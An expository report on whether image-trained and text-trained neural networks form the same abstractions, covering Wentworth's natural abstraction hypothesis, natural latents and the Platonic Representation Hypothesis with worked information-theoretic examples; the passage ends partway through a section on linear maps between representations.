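# Whether abstractions learned from images and from text are the same: the natural abstraction hypothesis across input modalities

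## What is being claimed about abstractions and types of input

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world favours certain high-level summaries, such as "tree" or "temperature", and that very different learners, human and artificial, will end up with roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set it out in 2021. If this is right, a neural network that learns only from pictures and another that learns only from text should form largely the same concepts, because both are learning about the same world. Whether they do depends partly on what one means by "the same concept".

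### Abstractions

An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a low-dimensional summary of a system that keeps the information needed to predict things outside that system. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Similarly, the computer-science text *1.2 Abstraction* describes how early astronomers treated a planet as a mass at a single point, ignoring its diameter, atmosphere and temperature because they made no difference to the orbit.

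The idea has a simple mathematical form. Write $X$ for the full state of the gear, $Y$ for something far away from it, and $f(X)$ for the summary. The summary is a good abstraction if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

for every $Y$ that is far enough away. Once you know the angle, the rest of the gear's detail tells you nothing more about $Y$. "Far away" means here that many noisy variables lie in between, and the noise wipes out the fine detail before it arrives. Real systems satisfy the equation only approximately. Note also that $f$ depends on $X$ alone. An astronomer who replaces the sun with a point mass can use that replacement for every planet and comet, and does not need a new summary for each.

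In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth illustrated "low-dimensional" with the water bottle on his desk. The bottle contains something like a mole of particles (roughly 6 × 10²³), but about six parameters summarise its position, and a lid that can open adds at most a few more.

### The hypothesis and its three parts

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the claim into three:

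- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical matters, and he hopes that theorems will eventually settle much of the question of convergence. How wide the "wide variety" of agents is remains open. When the host of the AXRP podcast asked which agents he had in mind, Wentworth said his mathematics did not yet cover this. In the comments on his 2021 post, he guessed that the answer involves limited computation and evolution, using "evolution" broadly to include stochastic gradient descent, a step-by-step method for training neural networks.

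The convergence claim is about what happens inside a learner. A reader of the post suggested testing it by checking whether different systems make the same predictions and recommend the same actions. Wentworth replied that this would test a different hypothesis, because two systems can behave identically while using very different internal structures.

Learners can converge without each having every abstraction. *Natural Abstractions*, a long exposition and critique of Wentworth's programme, describes learners as drawing different subsets from a common stock. One learner might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, while neither tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. Learners can also add to their subset later. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but acquires one after very few examples. The stock also consists of separate items. A learner could in principle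 track a blend of the gear's speed $\omega$ and temperature $T$, such as $a\omega + bT$, and varying $a$ and $b$ would give endlessly many abstractions, each slightly different from the next. Under the hypothesis, learners mostly use speed, temperature, or both instead of such blends.

### One set of abstractions or a limited choice

John Maxwell, a commenter on Wentworth's post, pointed out that the hypothesis conflates two ideas. His "unique abstraction hypothesis" says that humans and machines will converge on one definitive set of abstractions. His "useful abstraction hypothesis" says only that the number of good abstractions is limited. Different learners may use different ones, but there are few enough that a machine that learns many of them will probably learn the human ones too. Maxwell believed only this weaker version. Languages, cultures and even rival schools within one science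 divide up the same subject in different ways, even though human brains are far more alike than a brain and a neural network are.

Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigation, in which the navigator imagines a third island off to the side of the route and tracks its position relative to the stars during the voyage. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it could not have been, because the navigators sometimes made it up. The anthropologists' concepts did not match the navigators'. This mismatch is much easier to reconcile with a limited set of abstractions than with a unique one, because the sea and sky could determine which ways of navigating work, while each culture's tools and aims determine which of them it uses.

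Wentworth argues roughly this in his own replies. Data and values influence which abstractions a mind uses, but not which ones are available. An alien that cared about nothing on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree, but if it had one, it would be the same as ours and not just similar. One can also keep uniqueness and allow for differences by supposing that a single complete summary exists and that each learner captures the part its sensors and interests let it reach.

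If the set of abstractions is unique and every learner acquires all of it, any lasting difference between an image model's concepts and a text model's counts against the hypothesis. If learners only draw on a limited stock of abstractions, or capture parts of one summary, some difference is expected and the question is how large it is.

### How images and text enter a model

A modality is a type of input, such as images, text, audio or touch, that carries information about the world. An image reaches a model as a grid of pixels, each a set of numbers for brightness or colour that can change by tiny amounts. For a language model, software first cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of them a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model then looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers (the vector) that represents it inside the model. Text can't change by tiny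 amounts as an image can, because the vocabulary has no gradual steps between tokens such as "dog" and "cat".

From there on the two kinds of model have more in common. Each passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a vector of internal activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) conjectures that models of different modalities converge on one shared statistical model of reality. It defines a representation as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^n$ that gives each input a vector of $n$ numbers. People also use the word for the vector itself, as this report usually does below. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that high-level concepts often behave like approximately straight directions in the space of these vectors. The further a representation lies along the "dog" direction, the more strongly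 the model represents the input as doglike.

An abstraction is a fact about the world, such as the fact that the gear's angle carries the information that matters elsewhere. A representation is something in a model. The claim that representations will mirror abstractions could turn out to be false.

### The argument that the type of input should matter little

The step from the hypothesis to modalities appears in a 2021 post called *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence*, which *Natural Abstractions* describes as the largest earlier summary of Wentworth's ideas. The post makes the argument in a single parenthesis. Written out, it runs:

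1. A natural abstraction holds the information about a system that matters for prediction at a distance.
2. That information is present in every channel through which a learner might observe the system.
3. Learners that train to predict will find it.
4. Therefore the abstractions that learners form should vary little with the type of input.

A photograph of a dog that has just seen a ball roll down a hill has almost nothing in common, as data, with a sentence describing the scene. Yet a learner can use either one to guess what happens next, because both contain information about the dog. To predict well from either images or text, a learner needs to recognize the dog.

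The post says that abstractions will probably vary with the type of input, but that the variation should be limited if the hypothesis is true. Elsewhere it is more cautious, saying that a system without moving, three-dimensional visual data may well not form the abstractions that people do. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and the post attributes this partly to the classifiers being trained on still images, whereas humans evolved seeing moving, three-dimensional scenes.

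Interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a network represent, and most of the interpretability work the post discusses dealt with image classifiers. The post guesses that some of the techniques will transfer well to other settings, including language models. It says that one hurdle is that language is discrete while images are continuous, but that none of the hurdles is insurmountable. Its main example is a model that OpenAI trained on images and text together, in which a single unit responds to both pictures of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

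### Four things "the same abstraction" can mean

The premises above are about information. The guess about interpretability needs more, because a technique for reading a model depends on how the model stores information. *Natural Abstractions* makes this a central criticism of the theory, arguing that people who say two systems learn the same abstractions usually mean that one could recognise the abstractions and translate between them fairly easily, which information theory does not address. *Natural Latents* (2025) later gave conditions that guarantee translation between two models' variables. Saying that two systems learn the same abstractions could mean at least four things, and the concept "dog" shows how they differ.

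The weakest claim is that both models hold the same information. Suppose an image model is given photographs of a thousand scenes and a text model is given descriptions of them. If someone with unlimited computing power could work out from either model's activations which scenes contain a dog, then both models hold that information, though it may not be in a usable form. Wentworth remarked on AXRP that a system can behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with what looks like pure noise in the middle. *Natural Abstractions* makes the same point with a one-way permutation $g$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. $X$ and $g(X)$ share all their information, yet in practice $g(X)$ is no help in finding $X$. A text model that scrambled "dog" like this would still hold the information about dogs, but its internal layout would look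 nothing like the image model's.

A more demanding claim is that the two models have similar geometry, meaning that both arrange things in the same way, with dog near wolf, further from cat, and a long way from lorry. Huh and colleagues describe the arrangement by a kernel, $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$, which takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their representations as a measure of similarity. One can then compare two models' kernels without matching up the individual numbers in their vectors. But the kernels can agree well overall even if the models differ in what they classify as a dog. Both might place dogs close to wolves and far from lorries, yet have the boundary between dog and wolf in different places. Someone who used the overall layout to carry "dog" from the text model to the image model would then get a category that included some wolves.

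Transfer works when a direction found in one model still picks out the same concept after being mapped into another. For example, a researcher finds the direction that separates sentences about dogs from other sentences in a text model, uses a stated map to carry it into an image model, and checks whether it picks out photographs of dogs there. Huh and colleagues describe a related test called model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and see whether the combination still performs well. Successful transfer is useful, but it does not show that the two models' concepts are the same. Even a single network that accepts both images and text could have one detector for pictures of dogs and a separate one for the word "dog", with a simple map from one to the other.

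In the remaining case, a single internal feature, which may be a unit or a direction, responds to both the picture and the word, and changing it changes what the model does with both. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) reports a finding of this type about grammar. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, learned new nouns from images alone, then handled singular and plural for those nouns with the same internal subspaces they use for ordinary nouns. Two separate networks cannot literally share a feature, but they can have matching ones, such as the "Rosetta neurons" that Huh and colleagues mention, which are units in different vision models that respond to the same patterns.

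These four senses are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. A model could have one shared feature for "dog" but arrange nearly everything else differently for pictures and for text. It would then pass the last test for that concept and do badly on overall geometry. Evidence for one sense therefore doesn't establish the others.

Which sense holds matters in practice when a monitor is built from text but used on images. Someone who wants to find a concept inside a system will often start from text, because it is easy to write a few hundred sentences that involve the concept and a few hundred that do not. The system may then act on camera images. If one feature serves both modalities, a monitor built from the sentences will also work on the images. If the modalities share only information, or only a rough geometry, a monitor for dogs may miss a real dog or mistake a wolf for one, and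 further testing on sentences would not reveal the fault. Such errors matter little with dogs, but more if the concept is "injured person" and the system is driving a car.

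## When two types of input carry the same information

The second premise of the argument is false if taken literally, because not every channel through which a learner might observe a system carries the information that matters for prediction at a distance. Nobody can feel the colour of a mug, for example, and a photograph of two people shaking hands doesn't show what they agreed. A more useful version of the premise would specify which information two channels share and which concepts depend only on that information. Wentworth's notion of a natural latent makes this precise.

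### Mediation and redundancy

An introductory post, also called *Natural Latents*, opens with an art project. Alice draws random purple and green lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The two pictures then share the green lines and nothing else.

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Write $X_1$ and $X_2$ for what two channels deliver about the same object, and $\Lambda$ for the latent. In the 2025 paper *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell call $\Lambda$ natural if it meets two conditions:

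- Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$. Once you know $\Lambda$, one channel tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: each channel alone determines $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

To satisfy mediation, $\Lambda$ must include all the information the channels share, and to satisfy redundancy, it must include only that information. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

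We can measure how badly a latent $\Lambda$ fails with two errors, both in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let $H(A \mid B)$ be the uncertainty that remains about $A$ when you know $B$, and let $I(A;B \mid C)$ be the information that $A$ gives about $B$ when you know $C$. The mediation error is $\epsilon_{med} = I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{red}$ is the larger of $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$.

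Suppose an object is either a ball or a cube, and either red or blue, and that a separate fair coin decides each. Sight reveals both properties, and touch reveals only the shape. Shape is then an exact natural latent, because you can determine it from either sense and nothing else connects what you see with what you feel. Colour fails each of these conditions by 1 bit, because touch gives no information about colour, and knowing the colour doesn't explain why sight and touch always agree about the shape. Shape and colour together explain the agreement, but you can't determine both from touch.

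Suppose we replace touch with a caption that always names the shape and names the colour half the time, at random. If the latent is shape alone, it leaves an average of 0.5 bit of shared information unexplained, because picture and caption also agree about colour whenever the caption mentions it. If the latent is shape and colour, it explains everything the two share, but half the captions don't give the colour, so an average of 0.5 bit of the latent can't be determined from the caption.

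| Candidate latent | Touch: mediation error | Touch: redundancy error | Caption: mediation error | Caption: redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shape and colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

(Errors in bits, each channel paired with sight.)

If captions name the colour with probability $p$, the two errors are $p$ and $1-p$, so changing how often captions name the colour only moves error from one condition to the other. Choosing a different latent would not help either. *Natural Latents* shows that an exact natural latent exists only if some feature always agrees across the two observations and the observations are independent given that feature. Shape is the only feature that always agrees here, since a caption that omits colour fits a red ball and a blue one equally well. But picture and caption are not independent given shape, so this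 pair has no exact natural latent.

Whether a variable passes the redundancy test also depends on how one divides up the observations. Any small patch in a photograph of a bicycle frame reveals the frame's colour, so colour is redundant across patches of the picture but not across sight and touch. Counting only what every channel carries as a natural abstraction would make premise 2 true by definition, but colour would then stop being a natural abstraction as soon as touch counted as a channel. Sighted learners might still all converge on colour, so it seems better to follow *Natural Abstractions*, which separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a particular mathematical account of what those abstractions are.

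### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two systems can behave the same way but have different internal structures. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of $X_1$ and $X_2$. Their models agree on every prediction, $P(X_1, X_2)$, but may use quite different latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, to explain it. Both latents must satisfy mediation. Under the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

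In one direction, Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it must contain all the information they share. Alice can compute her latent from either one alone, so hers consists of shared information, and Bob's must therefore contain it. In the other direction, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially mediates between itself and $X_2$. Alice's guarantee covers this case only if she can compute her latent from $X_1$. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so she must be able to compute it from $X_2$ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

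Bob might keep track of an object's colour, gloss and resale value, but if his model explains why sight and touch agree, it also contains the object's shape. If his latent and shape are both natural latents, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

The theorem bears more directly on a model that takes both images and text than on separately trained models, because it assumes that Alice and Bob each model both channels and agree on their joint distribution. A model trained only on images or only on text has no joint distribution over pictures and captions. One could instead apply the theorem within each modality, taking the two halves of a photograph as one pair of observations and the two halves of a paragraph as another. Each pair might have a natural latent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the latent for photographs would match the latent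 for paragraphs. It does describe what separately trained models could have in common if each found everything the channels share.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's might be infeasible to compute, as with the encrypted representations mentioned earlier. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

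A natural latent isn't necessarily simple either. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, the natural latent is the entire content of $X_1$, however large. An abstraction is meant to be a small summary, and mediation and redundancy alone don't guarantee that.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real channels almost never satisfy the conditions exactly, so a good deal depends on how the guarantee degrades. If $\Lambda$ mediates to within $\epsilon_{med}$, and each channel determines another latent $\Lambda'$ to within $\epsilon_{red}$, then

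$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

In the example in *Natural Latents*, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which face came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The majority faces of the two batches nearly always match, except when the bias is close to one half, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority face to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess.

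The guarantee is useless when the caption states the colour only half the time. Suppose Alice's latent is shape and Bob's is shape and colour. Alice's latent is an exact function of Bob's. In the other direction, counting each channel's redundancy error separately sharpens the bound, giving 0.5 bit for mediation, 0 for sight and 0.5 for the caption. The total of 1 bit is exactly the uncertainty about colour of someone who knows only the shape, so errors of half a bit are enough to lose a whole one-bit concept. When applying the theorem to a concept, one should compare the errors with the size of that concept, since an error that is trivial beside a whole photograph may be as large as the information in the colour of one object in it.

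The requirement that Alice and Bob agree on their predictions is harder to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same research programme, gives a counterexample. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each a million bits long. Alice is nearly certain that $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, and Bob is nearly certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's theory a probability of about $2^{-50}$. About 50 bits of evidence would turn one view into the other, so their distributions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Despite this small difference, Alice's natural latent holds a million bits and Bob's holds none.

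One commenter objected that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds in this example, and that two models trained on slightly different data would not differ in this way. That seems right to me about what makes the example odd, but it means that the divergence is a poor measure of closeness for this purpose, and nobody has yet established a good one.

The post also partially fixes this by constructing each latent differently. Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they still disagree about how often each value occurs.

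It is also unclear how often natural latents exist. The 2025 theorem requires each channel to determine the latent almost exactly, which is a demanding condition for a photograph or a sentence. A looser version, the "stochastic" natural latent, requires only that once you have seen one channel, the other adds no information about the latent. A reader gave the example of temperature, which explains why a mirror fogs when your skin has goose pimples. You may learn as much about the temperature from the mirror as you could from your skin, and still not know the temperature. Both do reveal a coarser fact, whether it is cold enough for fog.

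Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a coarser, fully recoverable variable always exists when a stochastic one does. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in August 2025. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then showed that the proof relied on a false lemma about resampling, as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* acknowledges. The announcement now includes a correction and points to a new proof, which the programme published in August 2026. The translation theorem does not depend on this result, but it will apply to many more pairs of channels if the new proof is correct.

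### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Natural latents concern everything two channels share. Experimenters usually ask only how much information each channel carries about a target $Y$, such as the label in a classification task. Information about $Y$ is redundant if both channels carry it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it appears only when you combine them. If $Y$ is the colour of the object in the caption example, half a bit is redundant and half a bit is unique to sight.

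In an example of synergy, you see one object and feel another hidden in a bag, and each is a ball or a cube at random. Whether their shapes match is one bit of information, and neither sense alone gives you any of it. Sarcasm sometimes works like this, when someone gives praise in a flat tone. Such a concept is an exception to premise 2 because it may be useful for prediction but absent from each channel on its own.

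Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested how the mix of redundant and unique information affects representational similarity, meaning how far two models agree on which inputs are alike. Each example in their artificial data had two channels and a label that depended on eight binary features. They varied how many of these features appeared in only one channel, from none to all eight, with the rest appearing in both. They also passed the second channel through a scrambling network that changed its format without losing information, and made that network deeper to make the channels less alike. Then they trained a separate encoder on each channel, one layer deep for the first and one to ten layers deep for the second, and compared the encoders' representations.

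The highest similarity between any pair of encoders fell as the number of unique features rose. When nearly all the features were shared, a deeper encoder could undo the scrambling, and similarity rose with the encoder's depth relative to the scrambling network's. With many unique features, extra depth still improved performance on the task but no longer reliably increased similarity.

If an encoder's task depends on a feature found only in its own input, the encoder has to represent that feature, which makes it less similar to the other encoder. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues conclude that when two modalities contain different information, their encoders cannot be perfectly similar and also perform as well as possible. If so, some of the difference between a good image model and a good text model would come from each being good at its own task.

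They ran a similar test on existing models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. To reduce the shared information, they deleted a percentage of the characters in the text or replaced a percentage of the pixels with noise. They measured similarity as the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common. The maximum similarity again fell as the damage increased. With 5% damage, the language models that predicted text better were also more similar to DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on images alone. With 25% and 45% damage, that correlation disappeared.

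The artificial experiment is more convincing than the one that deletes letters. Deleting letters adds no new information to the picture, and it leaves misspelt fragments that the language model may fail to read. Lower similarity could therefore come from the lost information or from the model's failure to read the text. Well-formed captions that vary in how much they say about a picture would separate these causes better, which is one reason to look at measurements with several captions per image.

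The study's third set of experiments used real recordings and trained thirty models per modality for each dataset. In one dataset, the task was to identify a digit from its image and a recording of someone saying it. Nearly all the relevant information was redundant across the two modalities, and the correlation between similarity and performance was 0.94 for the image models and 0.97 for the audio models. Four other datasets involved judging emotion, sentiment, humour or sarcasm from video, sound and words. Their correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.53, and 13 of the 24 were negative. With only thirty models behind each correlation, most of these values are too small to be meaningful individually, but they are all much lower than those for the digit task.

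*To Align or Not to Align* (2025) follows this up by measuring redundant, unique and synergistic information separately and examines when it helps to make two encoders' representations more similar. It reports benefits when the modalities contain redundant information, even in complex real datasets.

### What pictures and words leave out

A caption leaves out most of the detail in a photograph. Suppose a cup is equally likely to stand at any of 1,024 positions along a shelf. A sharp photograph shows the exact position, which is 10 bits of information. A caption that always states only whether the cup is in the left or right half gives 1 bit, and that bit is an exact natural latent for the photograph and caption. The other 9 bits are unique to the photograph, so the two share position only at a coarse level. Texture is similar, since "shaggy" covers a broad class of coats without specifying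 where each hair lies. Because some captions are more detailed than others, the boundary between coarse and fine is blurred, as with colour above.

Image classifiers rely on texture, which raises a further difficulty. Pictures and captions can both show that something is a cat, but a classifier that identifies cats by their fur uses evidence that captions mostly lack. It may therefore draw the boundaries of the category differently from a model trained on text.

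A photograph can convey some of the information in a negative sentence. A clear photograph of an empty sofa shows that there is no dog on it, but it also shows that there is no cat or suitcase on it. The sentence "there is no dog on the sofa" mentions just one of the countless things that are absent, usually because someone expected a dog, and the photograph doesn't record that expectation. It also doesn't supply the general operation of "not", which works the same way in "not prime" and "not guilty".

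Ordinary photographs are even less likely to capture an abstract argument. A photograph of a courtroom doesn't show why a contract was void, although a photograph of the printed judgment gives the reasons word for word. Because an image can contain any argument that can be printed, the gap between images and text here comes from which pictures people take and put into training sets.

Text can also carry any picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can be written as a list of 150,528 brightness values, which contains exactly the same information as the image. Both errors are then zero, and the natural latent is the whole image. But in a list that runs row by row, the values for a pixel and the one directly below it are 672 numbers apart, and a model trained on prose is unlikely to have learned that they belong together. Writing the image as a list is another form of the scrambling network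 of Tjandrasuwita and colleagues. Premise 2 holds perfectly, but premise 3, which says that learners will find the information, is in doubt.

How much information images and text share also depends on whether we consider a single scene or the world in general. A caption may omit the color of a particular tomato, but a large body of text will include many statements that ripe tomatoes, blood and fire engines are red, and a learner can pick up a good deal about the concept of red from them. The bits counted above concern single scenes, as do experiments on paired pictures and captions. Both can understate how much the two modalities share about the general concept, even when they correctly measure how much a given picture and its caption share.

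With these qualifications, premise 2 is strongest for concepts that people can see and routinely put into words: kinds of object, rough shape, small numbers of things, rough arrangement and familiar actions. It holds in part for properties such as colour, which captions mention only sometimes. It is weakest for fine visual detail in images and for reasons, expectations and logical operations in text, and it fails for information available only when the two are combined. Huh and colleagues set these differences aside in their argument for convergence by assuming that each observation corresponds one-to-one with an underlying event in the world.

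## Why separately trained models might find the same abstractions

Even where images and text carry the same information, the argument still needs premise 3, that learners trained to predict will find that information and form the same abstractions from it. They might not, because many different networks can fit the same data equally well, and a network that learns from photographs never sees the sentences a language model learns from. The most developed case that the two will converge anyway is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only through shadows on the wall. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the conjecture is that models recover more of the reality behind both as they grow and train on more data.

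### Three pressures toward one representation

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence, which they call the multitask scaling, capacity and simplicity bias hypotheses.

The multitask argument is that the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer solutions work for all of them. A network that only has to tell dogs from lorries can use size, outline or the presence of wheels. If it must also tell dogs from wolves, name the breed and predict what the animal will do next, most of those solutions fail. Extra training data also rules out solutions, since every example is another constraint. Even a language model that only predicts the next word is in effect learning many tasks.

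However, the sets of solutions available to two models can both shrink without converging on the same solution. An image model's tasks may reward fine visual detail, while a text model's tasks reward knowledge of reasons and expectations. Tasks also constrain what information a network can extract from its representation more than how that information is arranged, so a network with an encrypted representation could perform equally well on them. Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems may not converge at all, since a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

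The capacity argument supposes that each training objective has a best representation. Small networks may be unable to compute it and may fall short in different ways, while large networks can all reach it even if their architectures differ. This assumes that the best representation is unique and that different objectives share it. Even if large networks do reach the best representation for their objective, the best one for filling in missing pixels may differ from the best one for predicting the next word.

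The evidence that larger models agree more is also disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that increasing a model's width or depth can by itself inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed some real convergence, and they regard it as an open question whether overall geometry converges.

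The simplicity argument addresses the worry that large networks could each fit the data in a different, needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits even when nothing in the objective penalises complexity, and that larger networks do so more strongly. But what counts as simple depends on the network and its input, as with the picture written out as a list of brightness values. A preference for simplicity will lead an image model and a text model to the same concepts only if those concepts are simple to compute from both pixels and tokens.

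### The formal argument from co-occurrence

These pressures might explain why models would agree, but they leave open what the models would agree on. Huh and colleagues offer one candidate, a table of how often events occur together.

Imagine the world as a sequence of events. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that two events from within a short stretch of time are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their overall probabilities. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two events is

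$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

It is positive if the events occur together more often than they would by chance, negative if less often, and zero if exactly as often.

Take an invented climate with light rain (A, probability 0.25), heavy rain (B, 0.25) and dry weather (C, 0.5). In a fifth of all pairs the weather stays the same, and in the rest the two events are independent. That gives these values:

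| Pair | Joint probability | Expected by chance | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A, or B with B | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 0.68 |
| A with B | 0.05 | 0.0625 | −0.32 |
| A with C, or B with C | 0.10 | 0.125 | −0.32 |
| C with C | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

(The joint probabilities are for one order of the pair, so A then B and B then A have 0.05 each.)

A contrastive learner trains by telling real pairs from fake ones. A real pair comes from the same stretch of time, while the two members of a fake pair come from independent draws. Suppose half the pairs are real. Light rain with light rain makes up 0.10 of the real pairs and 0.0625 of the fake ones, so the odds that such a pair is real are 1.6 to 1. The logarithm of 1.6 is 0.68, which is the PMI. More generally, if a share $p$ of the pairs is real, the log odds are

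$$\log_2 \frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)} = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + \log_2\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The learner computes its answer from the inner product of the two representations, $\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle$. It makes the fewest errors when this inner product equals the log odds, so training pushes the inner product toward the PMI plus a constant. (Using natural logarithms, as most training code does, only rescales everything.)

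In another common version of the objective, the learner picks the real partner out of a set of candidates. The added term could then depend on $a$. But the inner product and the PMI are both symmetric in $a$ and $b$, so if the inner products fit exactly, the term must again be the same for every event.

To extend this argument from a single learner to two modalities, Huh and colleagues assume that each event produces one observation in each modality, and that different events produce different observations. Each kind of weather then has its own picture and its own word. The pictures occur together as often as the events do, and so do the words. Since PMI depends only on these frequencies, pictures, words and events all have the same PMI table. An image learner and a text learner that have never shared any data would therefore learn the same inner products, apart from the constant.

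Now suppose the language has just one word, "rain", for both A and B. The word has probability 0.5, and it pairs with itself with probability 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30. Its PMI with itself is $\log_2(0.30/0.25) = 0.26$, instead of the 0.68 that each kind of rain has with itself. The image learner can still distinguish light rain from heavy rain, but the text learner cannot, and a larger network or more text of the same kind would not change that. The PMI between rain and dry weather is still −0.32 for both learners.

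Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only one-to-one observation. For other cases, they suggest only that the representation with less information will match the one with more, up to a limit that depends on how much information the two inputs share and on each model's capacity.

Not every table of numbers is a table of inner products, so vectors with the required inner products may not exist. They do exist for the weather table once 0.32 is added to every entry. The only nonzero entries are then those pairing an event with itself, and three perpendicular vectors with squared lengths 1, 1 and 0.58 have exactly these inner products.

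For larger worlds, Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is "smooth" enough, but the condition is strict. With $N$ events, the ratio $P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))$ for each event paired with itself must be at least $e^{N\delta}$ times the lowest ratio in the table, where $\delta$ is the spread of the PMI values between different events, in natural logarithms. With 1,000 events and a spread of only 0.1, that factor is about $10^{43}$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they note that models could converge without representing the table exactly.

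They also tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of pixel colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, calculated each pair's PMI, and arranged the colours so that those with high PMI lay close together. They also arranged 20 colours according to a language model's representations of their names. Both arrangements roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. This is encouraging, but colour is a favourable case because it varies smoothly along three dimensions and most of the main colours have common names.

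### Agreement up to a rotation or a linear map

Rotating or reflecting all of a model's vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, so two models can have the same inner products but different vectors. The PMI argument could therefore establish at most that two models' vectors match up to a rotation or reflection. The distances between inputs, and therefore their nearest neighbours, would then be the same in both models.

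Language models have more freedom because of how they make predictions. To predict the next token, a model compares its representation of the text so far, $f(x)$, with a separate output vector $g(y)$ for each possible token $y$. The probabilities depend on the inner products $\langle f(x), g(y)\rangle$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$\langle M f(x),\, (M^{-1})^{\top} g(y)\rangle = \langle f(x), g(y)\rangle,$$

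so one can apply $M$ to all the representations, make the matching change to the output vectors, and leave every prediction unchanged. A 2021 result by Roeder and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues cite, is that predictors of this kind are determined up to an invertible linear map. In other words, under suitable conditions, two that make the same predictions can differ only in this way.

Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can change which concepts are closest to each other. Suppose a model places "dog" at (0, 0), "wolf" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 2), so wolf is dog's nearest neighbour. If another model stretches the horizontal axis tenfold, wolf moves to (10, 0) and cat becomes the nearest neighbour. But any straight line that separates dogs from everything else in the first model still has a corresponding line that does so in the second. If two models' representations match up to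 a linear map, a concept can therefore be transferred between them, provided someone can find the map, but their geometry isn't necessarily similar.

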